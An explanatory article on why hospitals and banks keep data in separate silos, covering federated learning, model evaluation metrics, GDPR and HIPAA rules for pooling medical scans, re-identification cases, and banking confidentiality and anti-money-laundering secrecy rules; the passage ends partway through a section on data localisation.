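# Data silos in finance and healthcare: why organisations do not pool data for machine learning, and what follows for safety

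## What is a data silo, and why would anyone want to pool the data?

A data silo is a body of data that one organisation holds and others cannot use, for legal, commercial or technical reasons. A hospital's patient records, a bank's payment records and an insurer's claims files are all silos. Someone who wanted to study every heart attack in a country, or every fraudulent payment, would need data from hundreds of separate systems and would have permission to use few of them.

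Machine learning has made the separation a bigger problem. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from past examples, so it can learn only what they contain. Pooling means putting records from several organisations in one place, so that people can train or test a model on all of them.

### Why the data stay apart

People usually cite the law first when explaining data silos. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. In the United States, a health privacy law, HIPAA, binds healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors. Patients tell a doctor about a drug habit or a miscarriage because they expect the record to stay with the people who treat them, and these laws protect that expectation. Separate storage also limits the damage from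 a theft, because someone who breaks into one hospital's system gets only that hospital's records.

Organisations can have commercial reasons not to pool data even where no privacy law applies. Drug companies usually keep their large libraries of chemical compounds in-house because they compete with one another. Galtier and Meadon give this example in an essay for the OECD. Both work for Owkin, a company whose software trains models across hospitals without moving the records, so they stand to gain if the problem is large.

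Even when everyone is willing and the law allows the exchange, the data are still technically incompatible. One hospital may record blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and another in millimoles per litre. One may store a diagnosis as a code and another in a doctor's typed notes. Somebody has to reconcile these differences before using the data in a model, and the work is slow and expensive.

Data silos often have several causes at once. In *Federated Machine Learning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) blamed competition, privacy and complicated administrative procedures, and observed that even departments of the same company resist combining their data. Identifying the causes in a given case still matters because the remedies differ. For example, a common file format will not make a rival more willing to share data, and generous contract terms cannot make an unlawful transfer lawful.

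### Rows, columns and links

We can picture a dataset as a table with one row per person and one column per field, such as age or blood pressure. Organisations can hold different parts of that table in two ways.

In a horizontal split, organisations hold the same fields about different people. For example, two hospitals in different cities both record age, symptoms and test results, but they treat different patients. Pooling their data means stacking one table on top of the other.

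In a vertical split, organisations hold different fields about the same people. For example, a bank and a telephone company in the same city share many customers. The bank knows their incomes and loans, while the telephone company knows whom they call and whether they pay their bills on time. To pool their data, the two companies must work out which records belong to the same person and combine them. The matching can itself disclose information, since the telephone company may learn which of its customers use the bank.

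Yang and colleagues write *I* for the set of people, *X* for the fields and *Y* for the outcome that the model should predict. For two organisations, a horizontal split has *X*₁ = *X*₂ and *Y*₁ = *Y*₂ but *I*₁ ≠ *I*₂. A vertical split has *I*₁ = *I*₂ but *X*₁ ≠ *X*₂ and *Y*₁ ≠ *Y*₂. These equalities are idealised, since real companies' customers overlap only in part and two hospitals rarely record exactly the same things.

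Payments don't fit well into this table, because a payment is a link between two accounts and many kinds of financial crime are visible only in the pattern of links. For example, money may travel in a circle back to its owner, or flow from many accounts into one. When the accounts belong to different banks, each bank holds only the part of the payment network that involves its own customers.

The pieces do overlap. As Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, point out, both banks record a payment that passes between them, with its amount, time and direction. What each bank lacks is the rest of the other account's activity. They measure the gap with a ratio they call coverage:

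ρ = *n* / *N*

Here *N* is the total number of payments an account makes and receives, and *n* is the number that a particular outside bank can see. If an account at Bank B has 40 payments and ten of them involve customers of Bank A, then Bank A's coverage of that account is 0.25. Losavio and colleagues divided a simulated payment network among four silos and found coverage of 0.366, which fell to 0.245 with 32 silos. Coverage among real banks could well differ, since it depends on how customers and payments cluster.

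### Eight patients in each of twenty hospitals

Suppose twenty hospitals have each treated eight patients with a rare disease, and one patient in ten has an unusual form of it. The chance that a hospital has never treated the unusual form is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Eight or nine of the hospitals would probably have no example of it, and a model trained at one of them could not learn what it looks like. The pooled records would cover 160 patients, around 16 of them with the unusual form.

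Eight patients are also too few to test the model reliably. Recall is the share of true cases that a model finds. If the model finds six of the hospital's eight patients, recall is 75%, but one patient more or less would move that figure by 12.5 percentage points. The standard error measures how far chance alone tends to move such a figure. The usual formula gives √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 15 points. With 160 patients and the same recall, it gives 3.4 points. A hospital that uses all eight patients for testing also has none left for training.

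This arithmetic assumes that patients reach the hospitals at random and that all twenty hospitals diagnose the disease in the same way. If not, the 160 pooled cases are less useful than 160 cases from one careful clinic.

### A stolen payment that crosses three banks

At ten o'clock, a customer of Bank A sends £2,000 to an account at Bank B that she believes is her builder's. It belongs to a money mule, a person who lets criminals move money through their account, knowingly or not. Six minutes later, £1,900 moves to an account at Bank C, and five minutes after that, the holder of the Bank C account spends the money by debit card.

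Bank A sees a customer approve a payment to a tradesman, Bank B sees an account holder receive money and pay a bill, and Bank C sees a purchase. Each step is a little unusual, but none is alarming.

The speed is realistic. Westmore and Owen (2025), in *Following the Fraud*, studied £7.2 million that left the accounts of known money mules at Lloyds Bank in the summer of 2024. Of the money that came into these accounts, nearly 28% left within 15 minutes and a further 25% within the hour. About 60% of the accounts were more than a year old, so a bank that watched only new customers would miss many of them. The transactions are real, but they come from a single bank, which also funded the research, and cover only the mules it had identified.

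To estimate roughly what a joint view might add, suppose that one honest payment in fifty looks as odd as each step in the chain. A bank that flagged every payment this odd would raise 20,000 alerts per million honest payments, far too many to investigate. If the three kinds of oddity were independent, only one honest chain in 125,000 (50 × 50 × 50) would show all three. They are not fully independent, since people often pay rent soon after they are paid. The true gain would therefore be smaller, but the three weak signals together can still justify an alert that none would justify alone.

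*Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) attributes false alarms, as well as missed cases, to the isolation of banks. A large deposit followed by a large transfer looks suspicious to a bank that cannot see the house sale behind it. Singapore is already trying a pooled view with five banks, as Chiang reported in *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (2026).

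### How to tell whether a model is good

Precision is the share of a model's alerts that are true cases. It trades off against recall, because a model that raises more alerts will usually find more criminals but also flag more honest customers.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to criminals. *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, used the same 1% share in its simulated data. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is owned by central banks.) If a model flags 800 of the criminal accounts and 5% of the 99,000 honest ones, which is 4,950, recall is 80%. Precision is 800 out of 5,750, or 14%, so about six in seven of the accounts that investigators check would belong to innocent people. If the bank sets a stricter threshold and gets 1,000 alerts, of which 400 are correct, precision rises to 40% and recall falls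 to 40%.

Plain accuracy is of little use here. A model that never raised an alert would be right about 99% of the accounts.

AUC measures a model's performance without reference to any threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model in the example could have an AUC of about 0.9 and still have a precision of only 14%, because honest accounts outnumber criminal ones by 99 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. For rare diseases and rare crimes, AUC should therefore be reported with recall and precision.

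All these figures hold only for data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Galtier and Meadon imagine a model of heart-attack symptoms trained on data from clinics in a London suburb with a mostly young, white population; nobody should expect it to work across Britain.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways in which data can differ between sites, and each has a medical counterpart. One hospital's scanner may produce darker images than another's. A specialist clinic will have a higher proportion of sick patients than a village practice. The same disease may look different in old and young patients. The most awkward difference is that doctors at two hospitals may give different diagnoses for the same image. Pooling helps with the other differences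 by widening the range of examples, but it does not settle which diagnosis is right. A single shared model cannot agree with both doctors, however many records it is trained on, and may need adjusting to each site.

### What organisations can share

Moving complete files is only one option. Organisations can share a good deal less and still learn from one another.

| What moves | Example | What it may expose |
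|---|---|---|
| Raw records | A patient's file, with name and date of birth | Everything in the file |
| Pseudonymised records | The same file with a code in place of the name | The patient's identity, to anyone who can link the code or the details back |
| Summary statistics | The number of patients over 60 with a disease | Little about any one person, unless the group is very small |
| Model parameters | The numbers inside a trained model | Sometimes traces of the records that trained it |
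| Warnings about single accounts | A notice that an account may belong to a money mule | A serious suspicion about one customer |

Pseudonymised data replace direct identifiers with codes that someone could still link back to people. Anonymous data, from which no one can reasonably identify a person, fall outside the GDPR. The distinction is hard to maintain because people can be re-identified using outside information. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) warned that even an "anonymized" dataset can put people at risk once someone joins it to other data. Removing more detail makes the records safer but less useful. Galtier and Meadon note, for example, that a heart-attack model needs the patient's date of birth and sex.

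Federated learning leaves records where they are and exchanges model parameters instead, but these parameters can reveal information about the records. McMahan and colleagues gave the simple example of a model with a separate parameter for each word. An update computed from one person's typing changes only the parameters for the words that person used, so anyone who reads the update can identify those words. Updates from larger models, added together over many people, are harder to decode, though attacks remain possible.

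The amount of data shared is a poor guide to the harm it can do. In Project Hertha's design, the operator of a payment system looks for suspicious patterns across all the banks and sends each bank only risk indicators for particular accounts, which the bank then investigates. An indicator contains far less data than a transaction history, but it concerns one identifiable customer, who may lose the use of an account if it is wrong.

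### How researchers came to speak of silos

Researchers have long wanted to learn from scattered data without exposing it, and Avent and colleagues trace methods for computing on encrypted data back to the early 1980s. The term "federated learning" is much newer. McMahan and colleagues, all at Google, introduced it in 2016 for training a model on people's phones without collecting what they had typed or photographed. Their work dealt with data belonging to a great many individuals rather than to hospitals or banks.

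In February 2019 Yang and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Chinese online bank Webank, extended federated learning to organisations. They wrote that data in most industries exist as "isolated islands", and they divided federated learning into horizontal and vertical categories. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) credits them with both the extension and the categories. In December 2019 Avent and colleagues introduced the names still used for the two settings. "Cross-device" learning may involve up to ten billion phones, most of them unavailable at any moment. "Cross-silo" learning typically involves two to a hundred organisations, which are nearly always available and may be competitors.

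Much of the later research kept the priorities of the phone setting, such as reducing the amount of data sent over slow connections. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who had worked on projects between organisations, mainly in healthcare and finance. The interviewees talked about trust, who would pay, and how hard it was to establish what privacy law required of them. Few mentioned slow connections as a major problem.

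## What do the GDPR and health privacy rules allow hospitals to pool?

A single case makes it easier to see what privacy law requires, which Kuo and colleagues' interviewees found so hard to establish. Suppose five hospitals, two in Germany, two in France and one in Italy, want to train a model that finds tumours in head scans. Each would copy 20,000 scans, with the radiologists' reports, to a server at one of the German hospitals. The patients had the scans for their own treatment, some of them ten years ago, and nobody mentioned machine learning to them.

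The GDPR protects only living people, so it does not cover scans of patients who have died, although national rules on medical confidentiality usually still apply. To pool scans of living patients, hospitals must satisfy several articles of the GDPR at once.

### Who answers for the pool

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Each hospital is the controller of its own treatment records. The five would choose the project's purpose and method together, so Article 26 would make them joint controllers of the pool. They would have to agree who answers patients' requests, who secures the server and who reports a breach. That agreement does not bind patients, so a French patient may take a complaint about the German server to the French hospital. Under Article 82, that hospital can owe the patient full compensation for harm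 that a partner caused, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

A cloud company that stores the scans on the hospitals' instructions is a processor, and Article 28 requires the hospitals to have a contract with it. A software firm that keeps the scans for its own products becomes a controller, because it is using them for its own purpose. Article 35 also requires the hospitals to assess the risks to patients before they start, as with any large-scale use of health data. The law permits shared control on these conditions, but the shared liability gives a cautious hospital a reason not to take part.

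### Two legal grounds for every record

The project needs one of the six lawful bases that Article 6 lists for using personal data. Consent is the most obvious, but the hospitals would have to trace up to 100,000 former patients, any of whom could refuse or later withdraw. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, warned in a 2019 opinion on clinical trials that a sick person may not feel free to refuse.

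A public university hospital can often rely instead on a task in the public interest, if national law charges it with doing research. A private clinic can rely on its legitimate interests, unless the patients' interests outweigh them. Public authorities cannot use that basis for their official tasks. Article 6 therefore permits the project, but the five hospitals may rely on different legal bases, which give patients different rights. A patient who consented can withdraw that consent, while one whose hospital relied on the public interest can only object, and the hospital may have grounds to refuse.

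Using health data requires a second legal ground, because Article 9 prohibits it unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another, for diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, lets a radiologist read the scan but is an uncertain basis for building a model that other hospitals will use. The best fit is the exception for scientific research, in Article 9(2)(j), which applies only where EU or national law provides for the research and sets safeguards. The hospitals must therefore find a law that lifts the prohibition in each of the three countries.

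### From treatment to training

Training a model on treatment records is a secondary use. Article 5 of the GDPR forbids hospitals from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, but it treats scientific research as compatible if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place. This helps pooling projects considerably, but only if they count as research.

The GDPR does not define research, but under its preamble the term should be read broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, took a narrower view in 2020: research should aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing rather than serve mainly private interests. Developing a model that the hospitals describe in a journal and give away would probably count as research under either reading, but the law leaves it unclear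 whether developing one that a partner plans to sell would.

The hospitals must also pool only the data they need, a rule known as data minimisation. The rule permits pooling, but they must be able to justify every field they copy. They can remove names and addresses, replace a date of birth with an age, and leave out parts of the file unrelated to the scan. Radiologists' reports are harder to clean because doctors type names and family details into them. A regulator may also ask why the scans have to move at all if the hospitals could train the model by federated learning.

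Article 89 also requires researchers to work without identifying people wherever the research allows it, and mentions pseudonymisation as a safeguard. Where these safeguards are in place, it lets national law restrict patients' rights to see their data, correct it or object to its use in research.

The GDPR's rules on informing patients can be stricter for the hospital that collected the data than for an organisation that received it. Under Article 14, an organisation that got the data from someone else need not inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort and the purpose is research. Article 13, which applies when a hospital collected the data from its own patients, has no such exception. Read strictly, it could require a hospital to write to 20,000 patients before reusing their scans, while a university that received the same scans could put a notice on its website.

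### Three countries, three sets of conditions

Article 9 lets each country add its own conditions for health data, and all three have done so.

In France, a hospital can declare that its study follows a standard method published by the national regulator, the CNIL. The method for reusing existing records requires the hospital to inform patients individually, with limited exceptions, and to respect their objections. A study that does not follow the method needs the CNIL's authorisation.

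A 2024 German federal law lets hospitals reuse their own patients' records for research without consent. Hospitals generally cannot use this permission to share the records with others, except for publicly funded research networks. Germany's sixteen states also have their own hospital laws, so the two German hospitals may face different rules.

Italy normally requires consent for medical research. If a hospital cannot reach its patients without disproportionate effort, it instead needs an ethics committee's approval and must follow safeguards set by the national regulator. Until 2024 it also had to consult the regulator about each such study.

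None of the three countries bans the project outright, but the hospitals would need lawyers in each, and the strictest condition may apply to the whole pool. The European Health Data Space, a regulation that will route many requests to use health data through public bodies, should narrow the differences between the countries' rules from 2029.

### A partner in Boston

Suppose a hospital in Boston asks to join. Even letting its staff view the scans on the German server would count as a transfer outside the EU, which the GDPR permits only under certain conditions.

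The European Commission can declare that a country protects personal data adequately. In 2023 it did so for US organisations that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Only organisations under the authority of the US Federal Trade Commission or Department of Transportation can join, which leaves out most non-profit hospitals. These hospitals could instead sign the Commission's standard contract clauses, but since the 2020 *Schrems II* judgment they must also check whether US surveillance law would prevent the promises in the contract from being kept.

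These conditions have stopped research. *European Data Law Is Impeding Studies on Diabetes and Alzheimer's* (Rabesandratana, 2019) reports that a Finnish public health institute stopped sending data to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a long-running diabetes study, which held DNA from 32,000 Finns, because the NIH could not give the guarantees that the institute thought the GDPR required. Both sides were willing to work together and had done so since the 1990s.

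### When a pseudonymised scan is personal data

Everything so far assumes that the scans are personal data. If each hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, a laboratory that receives the scans cannot match the codes to patients. Does the GDPR still apply to the laboratory?

The leading answer comes from a case about Banco Popular Español, a bank that collapsed in 2017. After the collapse, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor agreed, but a lower EU court annulled its decision.

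The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the appeal, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025 (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*). It held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient if pseudonymisation prevents that recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people is part of their relationship with the organisation that collected their data. The agency therefore had to judge from its own point of view, at the time of collection, whether people were identifiable, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

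The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (Data Protection Report, 2025) points out that the regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR. The law firm Garrigues concluded that the sender must comply in full even if the recipient need not, because the sender can re-identify people from the code.

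This helps the five hospitals only modestly, because each still needs a lawful basis, an exception under Article 9 and a notice to patients. An outside laboratory that trains the model might fall outside the GDPR if it has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify a patient. That test depends on cost, time and available technology, so the answer can change as technology improves. The hospital that hosts the pool has a weaker claim to fall outside the GDPR than the laboratory, because it holds the key to its own patients' codes and may recognise patients whom a partner has also treated.

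Head scans are particularly hard to anonymise, because a detailed scan includes the shape of the face. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, photographed 84 volunteers and built images of their faces from their brain scans. Standard face-recognition software picked the right photograph as its first choice for 83% of them. Finding a face among 84 is much easier than finding one among millions, but a hospital could not safely assume that removing the name makes such a scan anonymous. Software can blur or remove the face, but this may damage the part of the image that the model needs.

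### When the trained model is personal data

A trained model can retain traces of its training records, so the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether the GDPR applies to the model as well as the records. The Board replied in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024.

The Board rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, what it did to limit memorisation, how well the model resisted known attacks, and whether outsiders can access the model.

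A model that returns only the probability of a tumour should pass the test more easily than one that generates images, because it has fewer ways to reproduce a scan. If the hospitals publish its parameters, however, anyone can attack it for as long as they like. The hospitals would have to run such attacks first and document the results. If the model fails the test, sending it to a new hospital means disclosing health data, which needs its own legal grounds.

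The Board also considered models trained on data the developer had no right to use. A regulator can order the developer to delete the data or, if necessary, the model. A hospital that takes over someone else's model should make appropriate checks that it was developed lawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, however, the earlier breach does not make its later use unlawful under the GDPR. The five hospitals have a strong reason to settle the legal grounds before training, because one partner's mistake could cause all of them to lose the model.

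The Opinion has one large gap for hospitals: the Board expressly left the special rules on health data out of its analysis.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would remove some of these doubts. As of December 2026, its changes to the GDPR are still only a proposal, so hospitals must follow the existing text. A companion law that delays parts of the EU's AI Act passed in July 2026, and it is easy to assume wrongly that the GDPR changes passed with it.

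The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the two can begin only then. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the privacy group noyb.

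The Commission proposed adding to the GDPR that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as codifying *EDPS v SRB*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). The member states' governments sided with him. They would keep the present definition and add rules on pseudonymisation, with guidance from the European Data Protection Board on which techniques work.

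Another proposal would create an exception to Article 9 for developing AI. A June 2026 draft of the governments' position, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, limits the exception to sensitive data that end up in a training set by accident, after the developer has tried to keep them out. The five hospitals would be training on scans deliberately, so they would still need the existing exceptions.

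The research provisions would help them more, although national conditions on health data would remain. The same draft lists features that distinguish scientific research, including method, independence and a contribution to general knowledge, and accepts that the results may have commercial uses. It would also excuse a hospital from informing its own patients about a research project if that took disproportionate effort, which would close the gap between Articles 13 and 14. The October position still included a definition of research and targeted exemptions, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

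### The same project under HIPAA

Now suppose all five hospitals are in the United States. HIPAA's Privacy Rule bars the organisations it covers from using or disclosing identifiable health information except in the ways it lists. It has no general requirement to find a lawful basis. Six of the listed exceptions could matter here.

| Route | What the hospitals must do | What they may pool |
|---|---|---|
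| Treatment, payment and operations | Show that the project fits one of these purposes | Identifiable records |
| Authorisation | Get a signed form from every patient | Whatever the form describes |
| Research waiver | Persuade a review board that the project meets the criteria | Identifiable records, but only the minimum necessary |
| Limited data set | Remove 16 kinds of direct identifier and sign a data use agreement | Records with full dates, ages, towns and postcodes |
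| Removal of 18 identifiers | Remove them and have no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone | The remaining data, free of HIPAA |
| Expert determination | Have a qualified expert document that the risk of identification is very small | Whatever the expert approves, free of HIPAA |

"Operations" includes efforts to improve the quality of care. A hospital has a good argument that this covers training a model on its own records to catch tumours it misses. But the definition excludes work whose primary purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge. A hospital may also generally share records for another hospital's quality work only if both have treated the patient. Five unrelated hospitals would therefore have limited scope to pool records this way, although hospitals that formally run a joint care arrangement have more freedom.

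Hospitals have to find the patients to get their authorisation, just as they do to get consent under the GDPR. A review board can waive authorisation for studies in which that is impracticable. The board must find that the project poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, with a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible. It must also find that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, or without the identifiable information. HIPAA lets all five hospitals rely on one board's decision.

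Hospitals can share a limited data set without patients' signed authorisation or a waiver. The recipient must agree in a contract not to identify or contact the patients, and to use the data only for research, public health or healthcare operations. The data set can include dates, which can be valuable because a model may need the time between two scans to estimate how fast a tumour grew.

The last two routes take data out of HIPAA. Removing the 18 identifiers is mostly mechanical. Hospitals remove names, record numbers and contact details, reduce dates to the year, and put all ages over 89 in a single group. They keep only the first three digits of a postcode, and remove those too if 20,000 people or fewer live in the area they cover. The list also includes full-face photographs "and any comparable images", which may well cover a head scan that someone could use to rebuild the face. The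 hospitals would be wise to remove the faces from such scans or to hire an expert.

Under HIPAA, a hospital may keep a key that links the remaining data to its patients, as long as it does not disclose the key or derive the codes from patient information. HIPAA then no longer protects the coded records, but under the GDPR they would remain personal data for that hospital. HIPAA's expert determination method is closer to the approach in *EDPS v SRB*, because the expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify patients from the data.

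HIPAA is also looser than the GDPR because it regulates particular organisations rather than the data itself. Once a hospital has lawfully removed the identifiers, a technology company can buy the records, and HIPAA does not forbid that company from trying to work out whose they are. Some states have laws against this, and California banned most such attempts in 2020. State laws can also be stricter on other points, so a project across five states may face several sets of rules, as in Europe.

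### The governor's hospital record

The strictness about postcodes and birth dates is due in large part to one demonstration. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers a file covering roughly 135,000 people. The agency had removed the names but left in each person's postcode, date of birth and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. It cost $20 and gave the same three details alongside names. Six people on the list had Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his postcode. Sweeney could therefore find his diagnoses and prescriptions in the agency's file.

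This worked because few people in a postcode share both a birth date and a sex. In a postcode with 25,000 residents, eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 58,400 combinations (365 × 80 × 2), so each contains fewer than one person on average. If the file has only sex, year of birth and an area of at least 20,000 people, there are 160 combinations, each shared by at least 125 people on average. Real populations are less evenly spread, and very old people stand out more, so HIPAA groups them together.

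Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-Identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argued that the case proved less than people supposed. Many Cambridge residents were not on the voter list, so a man missing from it could have shared all three of Weld's details. Weld had also collapsed in public, and news reports of his hospital stay helped to confirm the match.

Records that meet the HIPAA standard have resisted the same kind of attack fairly well. In *Harder Than You Think*, Kwok, Davern and colleagues (2011) compared about 15,000 such hospital records with commercial data and correctly identified two people. That result does not extend to head scans, or to long medical histories in which the pattern of visits may be unique. It also predates today's tools for searching and matching personal information.

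### How much of the blocking is the law?

Neither law prohibits hospitals from pooling scans, and researchers have released large collections under both. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) contains 377,110 chest X-ray images from a Boston hospital, with the identifiers on HIPAA's list removed. *PadChest* (Bustos, Pertusa and colleagues, 2020) contains more than 160,000 from a hospital in Spain. Other researchers can download both and train one model on them. A chest X-ray reveals less about a person's appearance than a head scan does, so these releases don't settle whether hospitals can share head scans in the same way.

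In their editorial *The Evolving Ethics of Medical Data Stewardship*, Kesner, Li and Koo (2025) nevertheless hold the law largely responsible for medical data silos. They argue that HIPAA makes privacy "supreme" and holds back discoveries that would help patients, but they offer no measurements. The six routes through HIPAA show that this overstates how strict the rule is, though a project can still fail if using one of those routes takes a year of paperwork.

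There is better evidence that the paperwork is slow and inconsistent. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes how the review boards of 43 American veterans' clinics handled one low-risk study. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 demanded a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals, or about 109 hours per clinic. All the boards applied the same federal rules, so the law alone cannot explain the differences. The United States now requires a single board for most federally funded studies that span several sites, which should reduce this waste.

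*Influence of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research* (Ness, 2007) surveyed 1,527 epidemiologists. About two-thirds thought the rule had made research considerably harder, and only about a quarter thought it had done much for participants' confidentiality. These are the opinions of people the rule burdens, and researchers with a grievance were probably more likely to reply.

In Europe, more of the uncertainty is in the law itself. Hansen, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the EU Member States' Rules on Health Data in the Light of GDPR*, a study for the European Commission, found that countries relied on different legal grounds for the same kinds of research. A hospital lawyer who hesitates over the five-hospital project may therefore be reading the law correctly. The lawyer also has an incentive to refuse, because the hospital could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its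 turnover, whichever is higher, for pooling data unlawfully, but would not be fined for refusing.

The safeguards also help hospitals obtain the data. The American Medical Association's ethics code, which Kesner and colleagues cite, holds that confidentiality encourages patients to speak openly with their doctors. If patients said less, their records would be less useful for both treatment and training. In a national US survey (Agaku, Adisa and colleagues, 2014), about 12% of adults had withheld information from a health professional because they worried about its security. People who felt they had little say over the use of their records were more likely to have done so. The survey cannot show that a lack of control caused people to withhold information, or how many more would do so if hospitals pooled records freely. But withheld information is hard to recover later, because a model cannot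 distinguish a patient who does not drink from one who chose not to mention it.

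## Which rules keep banks from sharing customer data?

A bank in the EU needs a lawful basis under the GDPR to share a customer's records, just as a hospital does. The bank's position is easier in one way, because payments and balances are not in themselves sensitive data under Article 9, although a payment to a clinic or a trade union can reveal such data. But banks also have obligations of their own, some of them much older than privacy law.

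In the first section's example, a money mule at Bank B passed most of the stolen £2,000 on to Bank C. Bank B might want to warn Bank C about one suspicious payment. The three banks might also want to pool all their customers' payments and train a model to recognise such chains, but the law treats pooling very differently from a single warning.

### The duty of confidentiality

English courts have recognised a bank's duty of confidentiality since *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924). Tournier's account was overdrawn by a little under ten pounds. The branch manager telephoned his employer to get his address, and mentioned the overdraft and that Tournier seemed to be betting. The employer did not renew his contract. The Court of Appeal held that a bank implicitly promises to keep its customers' affairs secret unless the law compels disclosure, the bank has a duty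 to the public to disclose, the bank's own interests require it, or the customer consents.

Bank B could argue that a warning about a mule falls under the second or third exception. It might well be right, but it would have to prove this in court after the customer had sued.

Some countries make it a crime to disclose bank customers' data. Under Article 47 of the Swiss Banking Act, an employee who deliberately reveals a customer's data can go to prison for up to three years. Luxembourg and Singapore also have criminal penalties. Such laws give compliance officers a personal reason to refuse a request for data, even when sharing it would benefit the bank. Customers can waive secrecy, but money mules have little reason to do so.

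### The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act

US federal law is more permissive. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 lets a bank give a customer's non-public information to an unaffiliated company if the bank first tells the customer and offers a chance to opt out, and the customer does not opt out. California requires the customer's permission in advance.

The federal opt-out has exceptions because a thief could otherwise use it to stop a bank from warning others. A bank can share data without the customer's permission "to protect against or prevent actual or potential fraud", to carry out a payment the customer requested, or to report to a credit bureau. A company that receives data under one of these exceptions may use the data only for that purpose, so a bank could not use another bank's fraud records to sell loans.

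The Act's implementing rules also exempt information that does not identify a consumer, such as "blind data" without names, addresses or account numbers. The GDPR is stricter about coded records.

### Why banks keep suspicion reports secret

Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. In the United States, banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Other countries have similar financial intelligence units.

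"Tipping off" means letting a suspect learn of a report or an investigation. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains that a suspect who hears of a report may destroy evidence, move the money or flee. Secrecy also protects innocent customers, since a report records only a suspicion and many reports uncover no crime.

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024, most of which applies from July 2027, forbids banks from telling the customer "or other third persons", including other banks, that they have made a report or are analysing someone's transactions. Article 73 makes exceptions for companies in the same group and for institutions involved in the same transaction.

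If the three banks were in the EU, this exception would let Banks A and B discuss their suspicions about the first payment, and Banks B and C discuss the second. Banks A and C have no transaction in common, so on a literal reading Bank A could not use the exception to tell Bank C of its suspicions, even while Bank C held the stolen money. They would need another legal route.

Under US law, a bank may discuss the transactions and documents behind a suspicious activity report, but it must not disclose the report or anything that would reveal that it exists. Five federal agencies explained this in a September 2026 joint statement on what banks may tell customers. OCC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* (2026), a bulletin from the national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, summarises the statement.

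This secrecy makes it particularly hard for banks to pool training data on money laundering. A model that learns from examples usually needs a label on each one, and a bank's past suspicion reports are an obvious source of those labels. If US banks pooled their payments with a column showing which accounts they had reported, they would reveal the existence of every report. The problem is smaller for fraud, because victims complain and their complaints can serve as labels, whereas laundering rarely has a victim who notices it.

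### Data that must stay in the country

Some governments require financial data to stay within their borders. In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to store full payment data only in India. The companies may process a domestic payment abroad but must then delete the foreign copy within a day. China's central bank has restricted the export of personal financial information since 2011. As a result, an international bank may be unable to pool records even among its own branches.

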